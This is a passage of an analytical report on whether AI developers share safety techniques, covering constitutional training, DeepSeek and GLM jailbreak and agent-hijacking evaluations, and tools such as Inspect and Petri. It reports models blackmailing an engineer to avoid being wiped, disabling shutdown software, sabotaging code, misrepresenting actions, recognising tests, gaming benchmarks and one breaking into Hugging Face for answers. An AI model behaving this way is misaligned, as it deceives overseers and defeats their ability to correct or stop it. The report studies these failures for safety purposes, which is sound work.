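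### What the method saves

The AI judge supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic would otherwise have needed people to make. Constitutional training therefore lowers a running cost that adopters of RLHF such as Meta still had to pay. It also makes policy changes cheaper. When the assistant was too quick to accuse users, the researchers reworded some of the principles. If they had relied on human labels, they might have had to collect new ones.

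The method still takes a lot of human labor and computation. The starting model needs RLHF for helpfulness, and Anthropic used 135,296 human comparisons for that. People also wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, while a model wrote the other 140,335. Anthropic ran four rounds of critique and rewriting on every request, which meant generating about 730,000 critiques and as many rewrites. Other developers could reduce the computation by skipping the critiques, since large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without critiquing them first. Anthropic also paid contractors for more than 18,000 comparisons to find out whether the method had worked.

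Those contractors found the constitutional assistant less harmful than the RLHF versions at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF. Anthropic told the contractors to prefer explanations to evasions when two answers were equally harmless, but the human labels used to train the RLHF assistant were collected before it gave that instruction. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from the AI judge. Too much constitutional training led the assistant to add stock reassurances to its replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

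Better models make better judges. On 438 test comparisons, larger models came closer to the performance of reward models trained on human labels, and Bai and colleagues expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match it. Few organisations had a model that large in 2022, but many more can download one now. This has made the method easier to adopt, independently of any sharing of safety research.

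### Copying and parallel invention

Anthropic put its principles, example prompts and a selection of model responses online with the paper, which made the method fairly easy to copy. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the whole process at Stanford on Llama 3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta. Zhang replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO and reports that this saved a great deal of effort. An academic could thus combine labor-saving methods published by two different institutions.

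A resemblance between two companies' methods is weaker evidence. Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind had published written rules for a chatbot earlier in 2022, before Anthropic did, and Bai and colleagues contrast those carefully designed rules with their own principles, which they describe as ad hoc. Using a model as the judge was not a large step, because the rewards in RLHF already come from a model that imitates human judges. By 2026, developers commonly had a language model grade answers against written criteria. Some of them surely took the idea from Anthropic, but others could have reached it from DeepMind's rules or from ordinary RLHF.

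Sharing deserves less credit if a rival would have invented the same method a year later, because publication then saved the rival only a year and part of the work of discovering it. The safest cases to credit to sharing are those in which the adopter names its source.

### DeepSeek's version

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, used "the constitutional AI approach", and it cites Anthropic's paper. DeepSeek could check answers automatically for mathematics and some programming. For more general requests, it had DeepSeek-V3 vote on answers and used the votes as feedback, with written "constitutional inputs" to steer the result.

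This is good evidence that a published technique can reach a competitor in another country. It is much less clear that DeepSeek adopted the method for its original purpose. Anthropic built it to make an assistant harmless, and kept human labels for helpfulness. DeepSeek presents it as a way to generate rewards where no automatic check exists. It reports a large improvement in "subjective evaluations" and unspecified alignment effects, but its account of the method does not mention harmful requests or list the principles. The mathematics does not favour safety, so the same training will push a model towards principles about tone, brevity or political loyalty if it is given those.

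A September 2025 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gives some idea of how DeepSeek's models behaved afterwards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some tests used jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

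CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material that it reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of constitutional training. CAISI tested later DeepSeek models, not V3, and the American models differed from them in many other ways. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights, so the results would not reflect any filters in DeepSeek's own service. CAISI is also hardly neutral. NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American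 AI dominates". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese research institute tested 15 Chinese models in 2025, including two from DeepSeek, and rated nine as medium risk, but the institute anonymised most of its results, so they cannot settle the matter.

The evaluation shows that a company can use Anthropic's method by name and still release models that will help with almost anything when someone uses a well-known trick. A regulator or rival who heard only that DeepSeek used constitutional training would have learned very little about how safe its models were.

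### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 but published results only on capability and cost. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but that its safeguards nearly always failed under attack.

The closest successor to the 2025 safety tests examined a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

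GLM-5.2 did worse when the harmful purpose was less obvious. It refused none of the ten tasks that required an agent to build working attacks on browser software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though the American models had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their companies' added filters on. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone would run it at home. In a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

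Some developers are adding safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai told reporters in August that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. During long tasks, though, the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. These improvements suggest that safety came from later, deliberate work and not automatically from DeepSeek's training method.

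Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. When a developer of open-weight models adopts a safety technique, the technique protects people who use the model as released but does little against a determined person who has the weights.

### Sharing the rules themselves

If the principles determine what constitutional training achieves, publishing good principles may be as useful as publishing the method. Bai and colleagues argued that written principles would also make training more transparent. Anyone can read 16 principles in a few minutes, but nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even when a company releases them.

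The early principles were chosen for convenience in research. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, its family of models, is much longer and sets out how Claude should act and why. OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. Both companies have released versions under CC0, a licence that gives up copyright, so a rival may copy or rewrite the text without asking. It need not give credit, which makes reuse hard to trace. A company could also use ideas from either document without copying its wording.

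A specification is easy to copy, though some of its rules will not suit a rival, because it describes a particular product and the character its maker wants it to have. It also has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and even then the model might learn to recite the rules perfectly but ignore them when it acts. A developer that borrows a specification therefore needs a training method that turns the text into behaviour. Anthropic published such a method in May 2026.

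### *Teaching Claude Why*

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues set out to fix a failure that Anthropic had reported the year before. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one, a model working as an email agent learned that an engineer was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

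Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that this training didn't cover acting as an agent, so in that role the model fell back on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

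Training the model on scenarios like those in the test, the obvious remedy, helped surprisingly little. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers kept answers in which the AI resisted temptation. Results were much better when the researchers told the model to think about ethics and respect human decisions while it wrote the training answers, then deleted that instruction before training. These answers showed good behaviour and gave reasons for it.

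The training data that worked best resembled the test less. A user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI has nothing to gain and no action to take. Claude drafts a reply, then rewrites it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. The figures below are averages over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

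| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists temptation and reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Most of the benefit of the advice data came from the final rewrite. When the researchers left that step out, the rate was 19%.

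In separate experiments, they trained models on text resembling ordinary web pages, articles and stories. Some of it discussed the constitution, and some was fiction about AIs behaving well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet a large collection of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted after later reinforcement learning. Adding tools to conversational training exercises also helped, even though the model had no use for them.

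Training on close copies of the test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the only released models trained on the close copies, that score is weak evidence of safety. A rival that wanted to look safe could easily get the same score by training on close copies too.

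Even the better methods have limits. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. About two months later, the failures persisted across the industry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

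### What another developer would need

A developer that wanted to reproduce this work would need a specification, a model good enough to write and revise the data, the ability to train its own model at an early stage, and tests kept out of training. Every frontier developer has most of these already. Kutasov and colleagues published the steps for making the data, many of the prompts and several examples. Their document prompts have a slot where another company could paste its own constitution.

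The data is cheap to generate. At DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro, which CAISI lists as $3.48 per million output tokens, three million tokens cost about $10. Several drafts and a more expensive model might raise that to a few hundred dollars. Finding out which data to write was the expensive part, because the researchers had to train and test a model on each of many versions. Sharing should make the most difference for techniques like this, which are expensive to discover but cheap to use.

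Adoption of the method by rivals would also be more informative than their adoption of RLHF, because they would have less commercial reason to copy it. Customers notice when a chatbot answers questions well, but few will ever use one in a situation where it could blackmail an engineer.

It is harder to judge how much work other developers would need to do to adapt the methods. Anthropic ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models, with its own training systems and tests. It has applied the methods to each of its released models since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but this is only one company's experience. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other frontier developers will be able to use the techniques, but they warn that other companies' models may respond differently and that details they did not record may matter. They list replication at other laboratories as part of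 the remaining work.

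## Shared evaluations and testing tools

Developers that adapt a published training method also need tests, and good tests take a lot of work to invent. Somebody has to imagine how a model might misbehave, build a situation where it could, and decide what counts as misbehaviour. Publishing the test spares other developers most of that work.

A shared evaluation can also affect developers that never adopt it. Constitutional training only helps a company's models if the company uses it, but CAISI did not need DeepSeek's help to measure how easily people could jailbreak DeepSeek's models. Anyone who can download a model or pay for access to it can run a published test on it. Customers, governments and rivals can then compare companies' results on the same test, and a company that has neglected safety may have to explain a bad score.

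In the earlier example, such a comparison raises the value of care to a developer instead of lowering its cost. The rival facing a bill of $210m refused because it valued care at only $50m. If a bad public result would cost it another $200m in lost customers, care becomes worth $250m and the rival accepts. This works only if customers or regulators pay attention and there is a technique to adopt.

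### Inspect

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of frontier models. An Inspect evaluation has three parts, which AISI's documentation illustrates with a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. The first part is a dataset of questions and their correct answers. A question might describe a woman who leaves the room before a friend moves her boots, then ask where she will look for them.

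The second part is a chain of "solvers", the steps that lead from the question to the model's answer. In the example, one solver adds an instruction to reason step by step, the next sends the question to the model and collects its answer, and the last has the model criticise and improve that answer. The third part, the scorer, compares the result with the correct answer. A simple program can do this for multiple-choice questions, but the answers in this example are in prose, so Inspect uses a language model to judge whether they contain the right fact.

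Keeping the parts separate saves work, because a tester can run the same questions on another company's model just by changing the model's name. It also makes results easier to compare, because two teams that word their prompts differently, or grade more or less strictly, can get different scores from the same model. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations that, according to AISI, will run on any model. In June 2026 AISI also released a playbook of the methods it developed while testing frontier systems, which should pass on some of the practical knowledge that research papers leave out.

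### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, in October 2025 to automate much of the work of designing and running behavioural tests. A researcher describes a situation in a short text called a seed instruction. One model, the auditor, turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test. A third model, the judge, grades the transcript.

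One built-in seed tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor invents and plays the user, and writes the target's background instructions. It can also make up tools and fake their results, so that the target seems to be reading email or running code. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. After up to 30 turns, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as unprompted flattery, and cites the messages that support each score. Running the full set of seeds takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model fees.

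Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 seeds covering behaviours such as deception, power-seeking and cooperation with harmful requests. On an overall measure of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15, slightly better than GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o scored between about 0.42 and 0.44.

Anthropic wrote the test, and its newest model, Sonnet 4.5, came first. A company could favour its own models without meaning to, for example by testing for faults it had already worked to remove. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being in a test made precise comparisons difficult. It called the results provisional and advised users to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

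Petri's whistleblowing experiments show why the transcripts matter. Target models worked as agents in fictional companies and came across evidence of wrongdoing among routine documents. Some tried to report the company even when the supposed crime was putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story, but someone who saw only a high whistleblowing score might have concluded that they had strong principles.

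Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a second version with 70 new seeds, for a total of 181, and a fairer grading arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each acted as auditor, producing 362 conversations per target. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded every conversation, so each target received 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, with roughly equal results. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them when the auditor asked. A finding like that could embarrass a developer into taking more care, though it is hard to tell whether this one did.

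Later in 2026, Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools, so that people would regard the results as neutral. The current version runs on Inspect, and users can choose any developer's model for each of the three roles.

Petri has users outside Anthropic. AISI used a pre-release version when it tested Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. The other early users that Anthropic names are researchers on fellowship programmes. None of them is a rival frontier developer, so Petri's adoption is good evidence that governments and independent researchers will use a shared test, but little evidence that competitors will. This matters less than it would for a training method, because Petri's users can test a competitor's models even if the competitor doesn't adopt it.

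### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models using their own internal tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in four areas through a public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

| Area | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
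|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Whether a user could extract a secret password from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models |
| Invented facts | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 gave more correct answers but also more false ones |
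| Scheming | 13 tasks that tempted an agent to lie or cheat, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

The jailbreak scores were misleading. The main measure used only the tenth of attempts that produced the most harmful answers, so a harmless answer that the automatic grader mistook for harmful counted heavily. In one attempt, a user asked how a landlord could politely hide a dislike of babies, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to choose tenants and told the landlord to apply them to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure. After reading many such cases, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and Anthropic's. One real difference was that the Claude models were more likely than OpenAI's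 to answer a harmful question reworded to ask about the past.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best in Anthropic's half of the joint testing, which included tests for sabotage, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. According to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, models that were harder to misuse also tended to refuse more often, which made them less useful.

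OpenAI says that Anthropic's tests covered areas it had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing, and confirmed its own finding that reasoning models were more robust. It also concluded that more standardised testing software would make such exercises easier. OpenAI's results showed Anthropic that Claude was vulnerable to the rewording trick and that its caution about facts made it less useful. For the exercise, Anthropic had adapted its automated auditing agents to compare different companies' models, and it released Petri about two months after the results.

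The comparison between the companies was rough. OpenAI had developed nearly all the scheming tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, which should have put its models at a disadvantage. Yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI thought this kind of collaboration was becoming more important. But Anthropic, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, expected such closely coordinated work to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio". Techzine reports that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use.

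The two companies do not seem to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's index of its alignment research lists the 2025 exercise but no second one up to July 2026. The closest thing to a successor is the study by Lynch and colleagues, in which researchers from Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere tested several developers' models. One-sided testing is probably easier to sustain, because a developer can test a competitor's public model without a joint project.

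### Leaked tests and training to the score

Publishing a test makes it less reliable. Developers train their models on text from the web, so a public test and the discussion around it can end up in the next model's training data. The model may then have memorized the answers to a factual test or learned what testers want to see in a particular situation. A model can also search for the answers. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark.

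If a developer deliberately trains a model to score well on a safety test, the score may improve more than the model's behaviour does, as with Anthropic's blackmail test. A score can also rise without any extra safety work if the test mostly measures general capability.

Training against public tests can still help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once. They covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods substantially reduced the failures they targeted, the improvements generalised, and the models kept most of their general ability. This may have worked better because a narrow trick is less likely to satisfy many different tests than one. If so, a large shared collection of tests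 is useful for training as well as measurement, as long as testers keep other tests aside to check the result.

Developers can keep test sets private so that they don't end up in future training data, as Anthropic does with scenarios from its internal audits. But other developers can't use a secret test to find faults in their own models, and outsiders have to trust whoever reports the score. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to that developer. A reasonable compromise is to publish the software and a sample of the tests but keep the rest private. Publishing working jailbreaks helps attackers, so companies may prefer to exchange them in closed groups.

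Another option is to generate new scenarios for every run. Petri's auditor improvises each conversation from the seed, so a model has no fixed script to memorise. Anthropic's other open tool, Bloom, generates a set of tests for one chosen behaviour. But the same seed may produce a harder conversation for one model than for another, so testers need many runs to distinguish a small real difference from luck. Petri's seeds are also public, so a developer could still train its models on the same themes.

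### Models that recognise a test

New scenarios don't help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026) described this as a growing problem. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening.

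Shared tools may make it easier for models to recognize tests. If models learn to spot patterns in how Petri's auditor behaves, everyone who uses Petri gets less reliable results. This is a version of Bostrom's worry about shared flaws.

Some clues that a scenario is a test come from careless design, such as an implausible user or a tool that returns inconsistent results. Others can't be removed without also removing the temptation the test is meant to create. An agent with unusual authority, access to secrets and a reason to misuse them may suspect a test even when the details are consistent.

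To reduce the first kind of clue in Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to include more concrete detail and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a new version of any that seems unrealistic. Across the Claude models, the rate of test recognition typically fell by 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 40% of tests would still recognise about 21% with both changes.

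Anthropic counted only cases in which the model said it was in a test. It expected unspoken recognition of tests to fall too, but had no firm evidence that it did. To make the tests more realistic, the researchers had made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious and introduced them later. Some models missed these opportunities, so a low score could mean that a model had not noticed the chance to misbehave.

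In March 2026, Anthropic reported a more direct test of realism, in which a judge model compared a real conversation with one from Petri and tried to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose Petri's about half the time. In scenarios that gave the target a chance to cheat at programming, the judge chose Petri's only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8%, but in the most dramatic scenarios the situation itself still tended to reveal that it was a test.

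Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a newer add-on to Petri, Dish, which avoids some of the imitation by running the target inside real programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with their own instructions and tools. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* introduces a study that used test software built on Petri to evaluate Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. On standard programming tasks, the models did little better than chance at telling AISI's tests from real use. But routine programming offers few chances to do serious harm, so the tests that matter most for safety may remain the easiest to recognise.

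Testers can also start from real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, investigate whether outside evaluators, who can't see companies' private chats, could use public collections instead. Real users' messages contain no signs that a tester wrote them, but they are probably less useful for studying rare and dangerous situations, which ordinary users seldom create.

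### Outside testers

An independent tester has less reason than a developer to favour one company's models, and it can apply the same private tests to every company's models. The UK government says that AISI tests leading systems before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. In an article about the 2025 exercise, VentureBeat suggested that businesses could also use tests across developers when choosing a model.

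Outside testers still depend on developers to grant them more than basic access. In its alignment study, AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5, which makes it harder to tell whether GPT-5 behaved well because it recognised the test. Published software can't provide this access, but a government could require developers to grant it.

Testing also needs skilled people. To check its own audits, Anthropic ran an experiment with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with automated tools correctly identified the saboteurs. The automated agent alone found only one of the three, even though they did not try to hide what they were doing. Sharing tools such as Petri can therefore save other developers much of the cost of designing tests, but each must still pay experts to investigate the results for every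 new model.

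## Why a developer would share a safety technique or keep it private

Anthropic published Petri and the recipe for its ethical-advice data, but most developers keep their human preference data private. Both decisions can make commercial sense. A company with a useful safety technique has to weigh what it gains if rivals become safer against what it loses if they become better competitors.

### A rule for deciding

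A disaster at one AI company could be expensive for the others. Governments might restrict every developer, and frightened customers might give up on AI altogether. Sharing a technique makes such a disaster less likely, but the company loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. If it considers only its own interests, it should share when:

Δp × L > C

Here Δp is the fall in the chance of a rival's disaster, L is the company's own loss if that disaster happens, and C is the competitive advantage the company gives up by sharing.

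Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a technique would cut the chance of a rival's disaster from 3% to 2%, and that the disaster would cost the company $50bn. Sharing would then reduce the company's expected loss by $500m, so it should share the technique if keeping it private is worth less than that. The $500m threshold is sensitive to both assumptions.

| Assumption | Δp | L | Most the company should give up |
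|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 point | $50bn | $500m |
| The rival has only a one-in-five chance of adopting the technique | 0.2 points | $50bn | $100m |
| Customers mostly blame the rival | 1 point | $5bn | $50m |
| Both of these changes | 0.2 points | $5bn | $10m |

If secrecy is worth $200m, the company should share under the original numbers and keep the technique private in every other case.

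Nobody knows how to measure a one-point change in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. An estimate might range from 0.1 to 3 points, so sharing could be worth between $50m and $1.5bn. This uncertainty isn't in itself a reason for secrecy. If only the two extremes are possible and they are equally likely, the average is 1.55 points and sharing is worth $775m. Executives may still find secrecy easier to defend, because they can include lost sales in a forecast but not an avoided accident.

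How much a company loses from a rival's safety failure depends largely on whom customers blame. When a chatbot fails at a task, the customer can try a competitor's and switch. Serious safety failures are too rare for customers to compare models this way. If a rival's model blackmailed someone, a company would struggle to prove that its own model never would, and some customers would avoid AI in general. This gives companies a reason to share safety research even while they keep capabilities research private. The reason is weaker for everyday safety problems, such as refusing harmless requests, because customers can easily compare chatbots and a company can gain customers from a rival's mistakes.

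Whether a developer shares a technique also depends on its beliefs about the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how carefully each one trains, tests and inspects its models. A company that believes this should be willing to give up a good deal so that its rivals take care.

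Even a developer that would lose money in a disaster will share less than would be best for the world, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $1tn, including $50bn for the developer, and publishing a technique would lower the chance of it by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $10bn to the world but only $500m to the developer. If secrecy is worth $2bn to the developer, it will keep the technique private, although publishing would be worth five times that to the world.

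### Who pays for the research

Safety research could be underfunded even if every developer shared everything. The technique in the earlier worked example cost $100m to discover. Suppose five developers would each gain $40m from having it, after paying to adapt and run it. Together they would gain $200m, twice the cost of the research, but no single developer would spend $100m to gain $40m.

If the five developers split the $100m cost equally, each would gain $20m after paying its share. But if one refused to pay and the other four went ahead at $25m each, the one that refused would gain the full $40m. This free-rider problem makes such agreements fragile.

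Secrecy can make the research worth funding. If keeping the technique private brought the discoverer another $70m in sales, it would gain $110m from research that cost $100m, but the other four developers would not have the technique. Patents soften this trade-off by requiring inventors to publish in return for a temporary monopoly, whereas secrecy gives the discoverer an advantage without requiring it to publish.

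*On closed-door AI safety research*, the post that described safety hoarding, suggests that secrecy might have another benefit. If regulators or the public demanded safer models, it argues, each company would have to build its own safety team. That team would understand its methods better than one that copied them, and the company would have less time and money for making models more capable. But this is an expensive way to get safety. If discovering a technique costs $100m and adapting it costs $10m, five companies would spend $500m discovering it separately, compared with $140m if one discovered it and the other four adapted it.

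### What a developer gains by publishing

Publishing can also pay for itself. If G is what the publisher gains in recruits, reputation and influence, it should share when:

Δp × L + G > C

A large enough benefit from publication (G) would also solve the funding problem. In the five-developer example, a G of $70m would make the research worthwhile without any secrecy.

Recruitment may be the most dependable of these benefits, because researchers often want to publish and skilled ones can choose their employer. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect a good reputation for safety to help a company attract talented staff and customers, and to limit the damage to its name if one of its models is involved in a serious incident.

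Outsiders can credit a developer only for safety work they know about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks it first in five of six areas, partly for its transparency and technical research. OpenAI leads in risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral receive failing grades. A company that kept excellent safety methods secret would have trouble earning a good grade, though it is unclear how many customers choose a model based on such grades.

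Publishing a technique can also help a developer influence safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If such a body adopted one company's published test, that company would already have the software and staff to run it, which its competitors would still need to acquire.

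Doing the research also benefits the company, whether or not it publishes, by building absorptive capacity, the skill a firm needs to use other people's discoveries. Free-riding is therefore less attractive than it looks in the example, because a developer that does no safety research will spend more to adapt what others publish. It may also hear about fewer discoveries. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the closed-door post said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, and people with interesting results of their own are presumably more likely to hear about them.

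Bad publicity can make G negative. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that newspapers vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had blackmailed people in tests and contacted the authorities about users. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had seemed to present the reporting of users as a feature, though Anthropic's document had described the more drastic actions as "concerning extremes". A company that saw this might decide to keep its own tests for such behaviour private.

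### Does competition help or hurt?

Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competitive pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditing tool. He quotes Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that automated auditing finally gave the company a measure of alignment it could improve step by step. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not xAI, with significant progress. He warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

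Petri shows that a company facing strong commercial competition can build a good tool and give it away. The falling scores are weaker evidence, because companies might have improved their models for other reasons or trained them specifically to do well on the test.

Anthropic has long had a similar hope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the company's aim to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. By September 2026, though, he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that developers also needed to slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

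If customers pay more for a safe model, competition over safety also gives companies a reason to keep techniques private. The closed-door post describes several such motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to be ready before its competitors when stricter laws arrive. It might hide a technique that makes models more useful, such as one that stops them from cheating on programming tests. It might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it.

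Makers of self-driving cars already release little more crash data than the law requires, although sharing it could make every company's cars safer. The datasets they do share consist mostly of ordinary driving. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of these companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their employers an edge. One called data "the new gold" and explained that the first company to solve a problem would be the first to reach the market. Companies were also reluctant to share because useful crash data takes a lot of work to prepare and can reveal how their models and infrastructure work. Even sharing within a company caused political trouble.

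Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. The car industry also differs from AI because a car company has to demonstrate safety before it can sell rides, so which companies reach the market depends on their safety knowledge. AI developers have had much more freedom to release a model first and improve its safety later. If governments begin to require proof of safety before release, AI companies will value safety techniques more, but they may also guard them more closely. A law that raised the standard of care could therefore reduce sharing unless it also required companies to publish their techniques.

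### Which techniques companies have most reason to hide

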